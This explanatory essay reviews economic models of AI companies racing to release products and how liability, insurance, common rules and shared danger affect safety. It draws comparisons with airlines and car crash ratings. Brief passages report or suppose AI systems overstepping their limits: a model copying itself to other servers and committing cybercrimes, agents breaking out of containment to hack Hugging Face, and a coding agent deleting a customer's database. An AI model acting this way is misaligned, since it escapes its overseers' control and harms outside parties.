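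### Releasing before the tests are finished

AI companies mostly compete over ordinary products, which they release every few months. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) asked when two firms would release a new AI product before knowing whether it was safe.

Their model has two periods. Each firm can release its product in the first period, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it. A firm that supplies the whole market with a safe product for one period earns a profit of 1. Each product has a probability λ (lambda) of being unsafe. An unsafe product causes a disaster as soon as it goes on sale, after which the firm pays a liability of *L* and withdraws it. If both firms sell at the same time, they split the market, and each earns half the profit or pays half the liability.

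The products may share flaws, since many AI systems are built on the same few underlying models. The correlation ρ (rho) runs from 0, when one product's safety is independent of the other's, to 1, when both are safe or both are unsafe. Finally, a firm that releases a safe product first keeps a share *k*, more than half of the market, after its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to several factors, including that users' data improves the product, a better model helps its maker build the next one, and customers find it costly to switch.

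Suppose that tests always reveal an unsafe product, that λ is 0.2, *L* is 5 and ρ is 0.5, and that both periods count equally. A firm that releases alone in the first period has an 80% chance of earning 1 and a 20% chance of losing 5, so it expects to lose 0.2. In return, it may get a larger share of the market later. The larger share helps only if the rival's product is safe too, because otherwise the firm would have the whole market anyway. The probability that both products are safe is 0.72, so the expected gain from releasing first is 0.72 × (*k* − ½).

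If the rival is also releasing now, the two firms split the first period's loss. Joining in costs 0.1 instead of 0.2, and it prevents the rival from taking the larger share. The paper's formulas give these expected profits for one firm:

| First mover's share, *k* | Both wait | It releases alone | It waits, rival releases | Both release | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.34 | Both release |
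| 70% | 0.44 | 0.384 | 0.296 | 0.34 | Both wait or both release |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.312 | 0.368 | 0.34 | Both wait |

When the first mover keeps 80%, each firm earns more by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and end up with 0.34, when they could have had 0.44 by waiting, which is a race to the bottom. At 60%, each firm does better to wait regardless of the other's choice.

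When *k* is 70%, a firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or releasing. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both release, a race driven by fear of missing out. In this example, it can occur when *k* is between about 64% and 78%. Above 78%, both firms must race.

The two kinds of race need different remedies. If *k* is 70%, a firm that believes its rival's promise to wait has no reason to break its own. If *k* is 80%, a firm would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure that its rival would keep theirs, so only changing the payoffs or binding both firms can help.

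Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a similar position. They paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%.

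The researchers had expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead after two safe choices took fewer risks, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

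The experiment supports the idea that people match a rival's risks. But everyone in it had a rival, so it cannot show whether competition made them less careful than they would have been alone.

The more alike the products are, the more likely a race becomes. In the worked example, both firms would have to race once the first mover's share passed 81% if their risks were unrelated, but 75% would be enough if the risks were identical. With identical risks, a firm whose product is safe can be sure that its rival's is safe too, so it will have a competitor to get ahead of.

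### Waiting for a rival to take the risk

Competition can also make firms more cautious than is best for them jointly. This happens when tests are unreliable and a release reveals the flaws they miss. If two products have the same flaws, a firm can let its rival release first and learn from the result without taking that risk itself.

Suppose the risks are identical, each product has a 25% chance of being unsafe, tests catch an unsafe product 70% of the time, and *k* is 60%. With *L* still at 5, the paper's formulas give each firm an expected payoff of 0.125 if both release now and 0.056 if both wait. If only one releases, it expects to lose 0.05, while the firm that waits expects to gain 0.30. Both therefore wait, although they would expect to earn more than twice as much if they agreed to release together.

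Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. When a disaster would do great harm to other people, and later profits don't count for much more than present ones, society gains if neither firm releases early, so free-riding would protect the public even though it costs the firms money.

How competition distorts release decisions depends on how dangerous the product is. Choi and colleagues studied the case in which liability equals the profit from a safe product, both periods count equally, and λ is above one half. As λ rises from one half, competition first tends to cause a race to the bottom and then too much waiting. When λ is above about 0.73, no firm releases in the first period, and coordinating firms would also wait. A stronger first-mover advantage can turn the waiting back into a race, but only when λ is below two thirds.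 In this model, companies are most likely to race with moderately dangerous products.

### Why the right liability does not stop the race

When a firm decides whether to release, it ignores two effects on other people. One is any harm from a disaster beyond what it must pay. The other is *C*, the benefit to consumers beyond the price they pay. If *D* is the total harm from a disaster and tests are perfect, a firm with no competitors releases at once when

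(1 − λ) > λ*L*,

but society gains from an immediate release when

(1 − λ)(1 + *C*) > λ*D*.

These conditions are the same if *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*), so the right liability is less than the full harm. A firm that paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit would hold back some products that were worth releasing.

In the worked example with perfect tests, suppose a disaster would do harm of 10 and a safe product would give consumers a benefit of 1. The right liability is then 5, the amount the example already assumes. Yet at *k* = 80% both firms still race, and society's total gain is 1.36, compared with 1.76 if both wait.

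The correct liability makes the firms' *combined* profit rise and fall with the gain to society. But each firm cares about its own profit, and part of what it gains by releasing early comes from its rival. That transfer adds nothing to combined profit or to society's gain, and the liability rule does not affect it.

A court could discourage the race by raising liability. With *k* at 80%, raising it from 5 to above 6.16 would make each firm wait whatever its rival did. But it would also make a firm with no competitors and a 15% chance of an unsafe product delay release, even though society would gain from having the product at once. Choi and colleagues instead propose weakening first-mover advantages and encouraging more varied technology, for instance by supporting open-weight models and giving academic researchers more access to computing power and data. They see a case for direct regulation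 where those measures are too weak.

Their model may make the problem look easier to solve than it is, because it assumes that a firm can always pay what it owes and that withdrawing an unsafe product stops the harm. Neither would be true in the worst disasters. The model also takes each product's safety as given, so it shows when firms release products but not how much they spend on making them safer.

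### What the models assume about buyers

These models leave little room for customers to reward a careful company. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no customers. In Gan's model, labs serve customers with the computing power they don't use for research, but the revenue doesn't affect the labs' choices. Gan left out that effect to isolate the incentive to go faster. We can use such models to study how companies would race if buyers did not reward safety, but not to find out whether buyers do.

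Choi and colleagues note that part of the first mover's larger market share could come from customers' preference for proven safety. A product that is still on sale in the second period has survived the first, while a latecomer's may have a flaw that its tests missed. Customers who insist on a good safety record would then give firms another reason to release early. They would reward a firm for waiting only if they trusted its test results.

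The worked example suggests how strong that reward would need to be. Suppose the first mover would normally keep 80% of the market, but customers who make up 17% of the market refuse to buy from a firm that released without testing. The first mover then keeps only 63%, and both firms wait. A fairly small group of buyers could end this race if they knew which firm had done the tests.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents one of the few race models in which buyers punish carelessness. In each round, developers share the market in proportion to their speed, and careful ones pay for precautions. Those who skip precautions may be found out. If they are, nobody adopts their product and they earn nothing from the market in that round.

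Suppose the market is worth $12 billion a round, precautions cost each developer $1 billion, and a careless developer moves twice as fast as a careful one. Two careful developers earn $5 billion each. If one of them stops taking precautions, it earns $8 billion if nobody notices and nothing if somebody does. Leaving aside any prize for finishing the race, carelessness stops being more profitable once the chance of discovery reaches 37.5% a round. If only half the customers leave after a discovery, the chance has to reach 75%. If fewer than 37.5% of them would leave, carelessness is more profitable even if discovery is certain.

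Buyers would probably have less influence over a race to AGI than over a product launch. A company that expects lasting dominance from reaching AGI first may accept some lost sales. But it still needs customers or investors to pay for its computing power, so a large enough loss of business could slow it down.

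## The case that liability, common rules or shared danger decide the outcome

A company can please every customer and still do great damage to other people. Researchers who start from this fact argue that competition's effect on safety depends mainly on who bears the harm. If the company pays for it, rivalry can make the company more careful, as with Tsoy's travel agencies. If strangers bear it, rivalry gives the company another reason to save money on precautions. On this view, competition improves safety only when companies are liable for the harm they cause, when they must all follow the same limits, or when one disaster would ruin them all.

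### Harm that customers don't pay to prevent

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, made an early version of the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They asked why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulators, courts and customers have together made safety failures expensive in established industries. Drug makers still race to market, but their minimum level of safety is higher.

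AI developers face weaker versions of the same pressures. In 2018, Microsoft asked governments to regulate facial recognition, a technology it sold. Askell and colleagues explain that a seller might do this because safeguards against misuse cost money, and a company that isn't liable for what its customers do with the product may never earn that money back. If a rule makes every seller pay for safeguards, no seller loses business to a competitor without them.

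Liability would be a more direct remedy, but Askell and colleagues see several gaps in it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to any one company. Other harms fall on people who aren't born yet. A sudden leap in AI could give one company such an advantage that courts would act too late. Choi and colleagues showed that even where a court can set damages correctly, each company may still gain by releasing before its rival.

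### When insurance makes a developer careful

A company can't pay out more than it has, and lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it can't pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, counting its future profits, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that its model will do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to lose only $100 million, because bankruptcy limits what it pays. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would cut the expected damage by $500 million a year. It would cut the company's expected loss by only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to take it.

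Trout (2025), who works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance could correct this. If the developer had to insure itself for the full trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. The precaution would halve the premium, so the company would save money by spending $200 million on it. The law would have to require the insurance, since no company would volunteer to cover damages it could escape through bankruptcy. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies took less care when they couldn't have paid for an accident, and that insurance mandates could help.

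But insurance makes a developer less careful, because the insurer now pays for the harm. It reduces harm only if the insurer checks what the developer does and then adjusts the premium, insists on precautions or refuses cover. Insurers have sometimes done this well, but they have also underpriced risks to win market share, and even encouraged policyholders to hide information.

Trout expects insurance to add little where the victims are customers, who can already punish a careless seller, and to add most for large, rare accidents that injure outsiders. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

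Premiums alone would not stop a race. If each developer paid a premium equal to its expected losses, a solvent developer would face the same choice between speed and safety as it would without insurance. Insurers can at best guarantee a minimum level of safety, and they have some reason to do so because they don't care which of their policyholders wins. Financial weakness makes the problem worse. Trout draws on work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that firms take less care when they are more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident. A developer that fears running out of money before its next model will not worry much about a lawsuit five years away.

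Trout therefore proposes a narrow law that would require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single specialist insurer that they own together. The law would bar them from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to watch its rivals, because it would share the cost of their disasters. The scheme would be weakest in the worst cases, which Anthropic has warned insurers may be unable to cover. The chance that a government will rescue the company or its victims also lowers the incentive to take care.

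### What makes rivals keep to a limit

Where the law doesn't make companies pay, they may still agree to hold back together. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make this likelier:

- each company trusts the others to hold back
- all of them gain a lot if everyone does
- a company that holds back alone loses little
- a company that cheats on the others gains little
- all of them lose a lot if nobody holds back

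The invented example of the two developers shows how the conditions work together. Each earns $10 billion if both test and $8 billion if neither does, while a lone tester earns $5 billion and its rival $12 billion. Now suppose that a developer that skips the tests also expects to pay a penalty of *F* billion dollars, and that each believes its rival will test with probability *p*. Testing pays when

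10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > (12 − *F*)*p* + (8 − *F*)(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 3 − *F*.

A developer tests whatever it expects its rival to do if the penalty is above $3 billion, and doesn't test even if it is certain its rival will if the penalty is below $2 billion. Between those amounts, its decision depends on how confident it is that its rival will test. It needs to be more than 80% sure at $2.2 billion and more than 50% sure at $2.5 billion. A penalty in this range can therefore be enough to make developers test if they trust each other to do the same, even when it would be too small for developers who don't.

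Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Companies can correct false beliefs, such as the belief that their interests conflict more than they do. They can work together on safety research. They can open their development to outsiders, for instance by admitting visitors to the lab or explaining why they released a model. Finally, governments and others can reward careful companies, for instance with public praise or early access to the newest computing power, or punish careless ones, for instance with fines. Several American states have since made some of this compulsory by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

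Voluntary agreements have a mixed record. American nuclear plants belong to an industry body that inspects them and spreads good practice, and the federal nuclear regulator can punish those that fall short. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had no such arrangement, and Askell and colleagues report that experts generally rate it as less successful. They also concede that their analysis is too simple, because companies can invest in safety to any degree, can fall short without meaning to, and may not be able to tell whether their rivals have kept a promise.

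### Why airlines did not race to the bottom

Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, yet flying is extremely safe. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than one in 98 million. In 2020, Will Hunt of the University of California, Berkeley, studied whether AI was eroding that safety. Gupta's summary of the study, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), instead describes a gentle race to the top that includes voluntary testing and openness about mistakes. The study recommends a measured approach, applying AI standards first where a failure would not be critical.

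Passengers can no more judge aviation software than they can judge a complex AI model, as Askell and colleagues point out, so their scrutiny doesn't explain why flying became safe. But nobody can hide a crash, and the victims are mostly the airline's own customers, so protecting the buyer and preventing a catastrophe are nearly the same task. Aircraft makers must also get a regulator's approval before they sell a new design, which leaves little to gain from skipping the required tests. The industry learns from near misses too. Anyone who works in the system can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and safety scientists search the combined reports for early signs of trouble.

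Competition can still make products less safe despite these safeguards. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to match a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and the American regulator let the company do part of the approval work itself. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

AI has few of these advantages. A coding agent that deletes a customer's database is a little like a plane crash, because the customer sees and suffers the damage. But when a model helps a fraudster, its maker's customers may never hear of it. American developers can also release a model without a licence. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, said in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." Incident reporting is probably the cause of aviation's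 record that AI companies could copy most easily, since they could pool reports without waiting for a disaster or a licensing law.

Even aircraft makers don't rely on their own restraint. Their American trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), has asked regulators to keep a level playing field for AI across regions, so that differing rules don't cause a global race to the bottom.

### When a shared disaster slows the race

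If one disaster would ruin every company, each has a selfish reason to avoid it, even without a law. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when that reason is strong enough to slow two competing firms.

In the model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents how capable an AI the world can handle given the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, each period brings some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α (alpha) and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate, β (beta).

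If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a period. If both keep exactly to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but without danger. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth. Against this stands the *effective hazard*, the constant chance of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, possibly rising one. A constant hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so the two can be compared directly. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

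effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, this comes to 5% a period.

Below 5%, the firms race despite their fear of disaster, because a firm would earn more by racing ahead even if its rival stayed at the threshold.

Suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.20, and a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race whatever happens. While the firm leads, its own speed determines how far AI gets ahead of the threshold, so it can avoid the danger for a time by slowing down. In doing so, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 15% a period, in growth. If the hazard exceeds 15% a period, the leader prefers to slow down even though its rival is catching up, and a permanent race is no longer stable.

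Between 5% and 15%, the firms may either race or pace. Both would earn more if both paced, but a firm that slows down alone gives up its lead and gets only a short period of safety in return. An agreement would be most useful in this range, since both firms would want to keep it.

Hidden progress makes an agreement harder to keep. Suppose a new model stays secret for some time before its maker releases it. A firm that secretly races builds a lead before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing too. With a discount rate of 15% a period and a constant hazard above the threshold, the paper's formulas give these results:

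| Hazard per period | If progress is visible at once | Longest secrecy at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Both race | None |
| 7% | Both race or both pace | 2.0 periods |
| 10% | Both race or both pace | 5.8 periods |
| 12% | Both race or both pace | 9.6 periods |
| 16% | Both pace | Any length |

A race also remains possible, even at 16%, if there is any secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators working inside the lab.

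Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns it is behind can only gamble on a lower one. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a rival's move, so being watched deters them from cheating. This model suits most of what AI companies do, because they release new systems so often. Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit better if a company believes its next training run will decide the race.

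A shared danger can also come too late to help. In the 10% case, the paper's formulas imply that two level firms already past the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 periods. If it needs longer, they keep racing, because they would give up growth by waiting while the danger continued. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but the firms in this model can't speed it up.

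The argument covers only disasters that would hurt the companies. Scams that ruined thousands of people without reducing the companies' profits would not affect these calculations. The companies must also believe in the danger. If one company estimates the risk at 3% and the other at 12%, the first has no reason to slow down.

### What a common rule would add

Gan's model of three labs separates two reasons why a shared danger may not be enough to make labs careful. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize, and each lab considers only the part of the danger it adds that falls on itself.

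Arriving a month sooner raises a lab's expected profit by 0.25% because the money comes earlier, and by another 2.5% because the lab is more likely to win the prize. The lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, so it will accept another month of delay only if this cuts the danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the same pace for all three labs to maximise their joint profit, a cut of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay, because one of them would win the prize in any case.

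| Gan's scenario | Computing power used to make AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

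Removing the contest closes 63 of the 69 percentage points (91%) between the race and the unlimited common rule. But if each lab already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of that gap. The average of the two shares is about 65%, and it falls to 44% when Gan assumes that full speed brings a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

These shares depend partly on Gan's choice to make the contest just strong enough that three labs race at full speed. Comparing one careful lab with a common rule is more useful. A lab that slows almost to a stop on its own achieves 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

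Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. The audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. If every company raised safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond to the lower risk by racing faster.

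In theory, openness could replace a common rule. If every lab published its findings about capability immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's model would slow to the same pace as under the rule. But real open-source releases come late and leave much out, and foreign rivals, which the model does not include, can also read them.

### The slowdown calls and the charge of protecting incumbents

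In September 2026, the heads of rival companies asked for something like a common rule. Dario Amodei called in an essay for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the improvement of the best models. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed within 24 hours.

Their fears had become more concrete. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, such news raises the hazard that companies perceive. It could move them from a situation where only racing makes sense to one where they could also agree to slow down.

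Amodei's proposals varied widely in difficulty. The easiest was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, with badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow. Amodei also wanted the leading labs, with help from democratic governments, to agree on safety standards and speed limits. The hardest would be an agreement with China to limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

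The evaluators could shorten the period of secrecy that makes pacing fragile, but only if rivals believe them. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that evaluators are distrusted because some have close ties to the industry and share its funders.

Financial and political pressures worked against the rest of the plan. Martin described Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, with both preparing to sell shares to the public. AI stocks fell after the calls. President Trump repeated that he would not slow AI down and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" The accord the companies signed with him two weeks later left out the speed limit.

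Critics see a different motive in these calls. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Horowitz's own firm invests in AI start-ups, but economic research gives the warning some support. Gan's common rule is the one that maximises the labs' joint profit, which is also what a cartel tries to do. The largest firms would benefit if governments acted on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that fewer firms can mean a safer race.

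Askell and colleagues distinguish a price war from a race to the bottom on safety. A price war hurts every company but benefits customers, so competition law rightly forbids companies to agree to end it. A race to the bottom on safety hurts both the companies and the public, and the companies can agree to end it while still competing on price and quality. Gan likewise distinguishes safety standards and limits on research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

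The objection that a limit protects the leaders also holds only for some designs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms pace themselves, the leader waits at the safety threshold while the follower races to catch up, so the leader loses its advantage. If every company had to slow down by the same amount, the leader would stay ahead. Amodei asked for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", which doesn't specify whether a company far behind the leaders would have to obey them too.

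## What crash ratings did to car safety

Daniela Amodei compared Anthropic's reports on its models' flaws to a carmaker's published crash tests. But governments and insurers, not carmakers, ran the crash tests that changed cars. The results let buyers compare cars on safety, and carmakers began to compete for better ratings. Researchers have since measured what that competition achieved and found several dangers it did not address.

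### Whether safety sold in 1956

American carmakers long believed that "safety doesn't sell". The belief goes back to Ford's 1956 models, which the company advertised as safer than other cars. The campaign did not increase sales, and many in the industry drew that conclusion from it, according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements.

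Every Ford that year had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to give way slowly in a crash. Lap belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote these features. Chevrolet, which had restyled its cars, pulled ahead in sales during the winter. By late summer, Ford had stopped mentioning safety in its advertisements.

Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US transport department, checked the belief against the sales figures. Ford's factory sales fell 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Buyers ordered the padding on 45% of the cars. Between 11% and 14% ordered belts, depending on the source, compared with only 4% who had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford ran short of belts because it had expected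 fewer orders.

Most of these figures on options come from Ford and from Robert McNamara, the executive who championed the campaign. But *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an article on the car-history site Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence of a sales disaster. Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet, and it kept the safety features until at least 1959. The record contradicts the claim that safety drove customers away, but it doesn't show that safety attracted many new ones. A race to the top requires a company to gain something its rivals also want.

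Ford's rivals followed its lead for a few months. General Motors, which had said it would not offer seat belts, made them an option by late 1955. Ronan repeats claims, mostly from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, that General Motors executives then pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would hurt everyone's sales.

Buyers who wanted safety in 1956 also couldn't tell a good seat belt from a bad one by looking at it, and Ford's advertising could not solve that problem. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands that year, and 26 failed to meet minimum standards, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac sold as options.

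### How a crash becomes a grade

The US government's first car safety standards took effect in 1968, and in 1978 it began a programme of crash tests that let buyers compare models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded nonprofit, started its own tests in 1995. Euro NCAP followed in 1997 with the backing of seven European governments, the European Commission, and motoring and consumer groups (McCartt and Wells, 2010, *Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice*). None of these ratings has legal force, so they put pressure on carmakers only by influencing what people buy.

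Insurers have given IIHS and its sister institute about $600 million over the years, according to *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026). Insurers pay for injuries, so they save money when cars protect people better. IIHS grades some models without crashing them, by checking data from the carmaker's own test or giving a car the same grade as another with the same structure.

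*Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes how the IIHS side test works. A 1,500 kg barrier hits the stationary car at 50 km/h (31 mph). Engineers measure where the pillar between the front and back doors ends up relative to the driver's seat, and they record the forces on the dummy's head, neck, torso and pelvis. IIHS then grades the structure and each of the four body regions as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The worst measurement for a region sets that region's grade. A system of demerits combines the five grades into one.

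The front tests work similarly. In the small overlap test, a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front end, as it might hit a tree or the corner of another car. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, the grade depends on how far the structure pushes into the cabin, the measurements from the dummy, and the engineers' judgement of how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement.

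These grades have limited precision. When the tests were mostly frontal, the National Academies pointed out that testers crashed only one car of each model because of the cost. The published scores did not show how much a second crash might have differed from the first.

Because few buyers study the separate grades, IIHS gives the best-performing vehicles an award, either Top Safety Pick or the higher Top Safety Pick+. It changes the criteria in most years, usually making them stricter.

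### What an award did to sales

McCartt and Wells, who worked for IIHS, surveyed 928 American drivers by telephone in 2010. When interviewers read out a list of factors, 86% of drivers called safety very important in choosing a car. But when asked an open question about what they would look for, only 21% mentioned safety, half as many as mentioned fuel economy. Just 14% could name their own car's rating.

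In August 2012, IIHS published its first small overlap results, which covered a group of midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Only the Volvo S60 and one other model earned a good grade. IIHS also asked dealers about sales afterward. According to its report *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), dealers sold 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before.

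The second survey compared a winner with a loser. In May 2013 the Subaru Forester earned a good grade and the Jeep Patriot a poor one. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales*, reported on interviews with 275 dealers of each brand. Three quarters of the Subaru dealers, but only 12% of the Jeep dealers, noticed more interest in the tested model. Most also gave sales figures:

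| Cars sold by the surveyed dealers | Week before the results | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | 1,243 | 1,422 | +14% |
| Other Subaru models | 2,727 | 2,975 | +9% |
| Jeep Patriot | 426 | 419 | −2% |
| Other Jeep models | 1,888 | 1,906 | +1% |

If Forester sales had grown only as fast as those of other Subarus, the dealers would have sold about 66 fewer Foresters that week, or about one fewer for every four dealers. The rest of the rise may reflect a better image for the whole brand, as IIHS believes, or something unrelated to the test, and a comparison of two weeks can't show which. The second week included the Saturday of a holiday weekend, when many dealers hold sales. Jeep sales hardly rose that week despite the holiday, but Jeep dealers were more likely to refuse an interview (22% against 6%).

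The poor grade did little visible harm to the Patriot. Only 38% of its dealers had heard of the grade before the interview, and 5% recalled a customer who had second thoughts about Jeep because of crash tests. Some evidence suggests that losing an award reduces interest. Brumbelow found in *Web Traffic on IIHS.org Vehicle Rating Pages* that the pages of models that had just lost an award drew 16% fewer views after five weeks. But page views don't measure sales, and many visitors may be looking up a car they already own.

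*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) provides much better evidence. Comparing the sales of cars with and without an award would be misleading, because safer cars may also be better built, quieter or more stylish. Duong and Scott avoided this problem by using the yearly changes in the award criteria.

A car model with unchanged crash-test results can lose its IIHS award when IIHS begins to require a better grade on one test. If the model's sales then fall by more than those of similar models, the loss of the award is the likely reason. Duong and Scott applied this idea to new cars registered in Texas cities from 2014 to 2019. They held each car's grades on eight tests constant and controlled for differences between models and for each brand's sales in each city and year.

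They found that an award raises demand for a model by about 11%. An award would therefore raise a typical model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%. Meeting the criteria of earlier years had no clear effect on sales, as one would expect if the current award caused the increase.

The estimate reflects advertising as well as buyers' own concern for safety, because carmakers and dealers advertise their awards. That doesn't weaken the case that ratings reward safer design, since the maker gains the extra sales either way. A more serious limit is that the data covers only one state and a few years, during which the criteria changed only a handful of times.

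An 11% gain is possible even though few drivers know their own car's rating. Liu and colleagues explain that a carmaker's incentive depends on the buyers who are nearly undecided between its car and a rival's, so loyal customers can ignore the ratings without affecting it. A fairly small group of attentive buyers can be enough, as with the 17% of customers who stopped the race in the example based on Choi and colleagues' model.

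### How many lives the ratings saved

Carmakers responded quickly to new tests. When IIHS introduced the small overlap test in 2012, about 10% of the vehicles it tested earned a good grade and 40% earned a poor one. Liu and colleagues report that carmakers changed the structure of 97 models in response, and that by 2016 three quarters of those models earned a good grade.

These improvements might have happened anyway through general progress in car design. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), a conference paper independent of IIHS, tested this by comparing cars redesigned before and after the IIHS programme began in 1995. Designs from before the programme showed no improvement over time in the IIHS front crash test, while later designs improved steadily.

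Deaths followed the same pattern. The researchers used data on every American accident from 1991 to 2011 in which at least one driver died to estimate how a car's design year affected its driver's chance of dying in a head-on collision. Makers knew the tests were coming and could have timed their redesigns around them, so the researchers used the year each model was due for a redesign on its usual schedule. They found no trend in the risk of death before 1995 and a clear fall afterwards. By 2011 the improvement had reduced driver deaths in head-on collisions by about 10%, a fifth of the total fall over the period.

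The largest estimate comes from IIHS itself. Schumacher and colleagues calculated that its front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For each test, they first compared the death rate in cars with a good grade with the rate in all other graded cars. If the rate is 47% lower in the good cars, the *effectiveness* of a good grade, *E*, is 0.47. They then asked how many more people would have died in a given year if the share of good cars had never risen above its starting level:

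lives saved = *D* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*)

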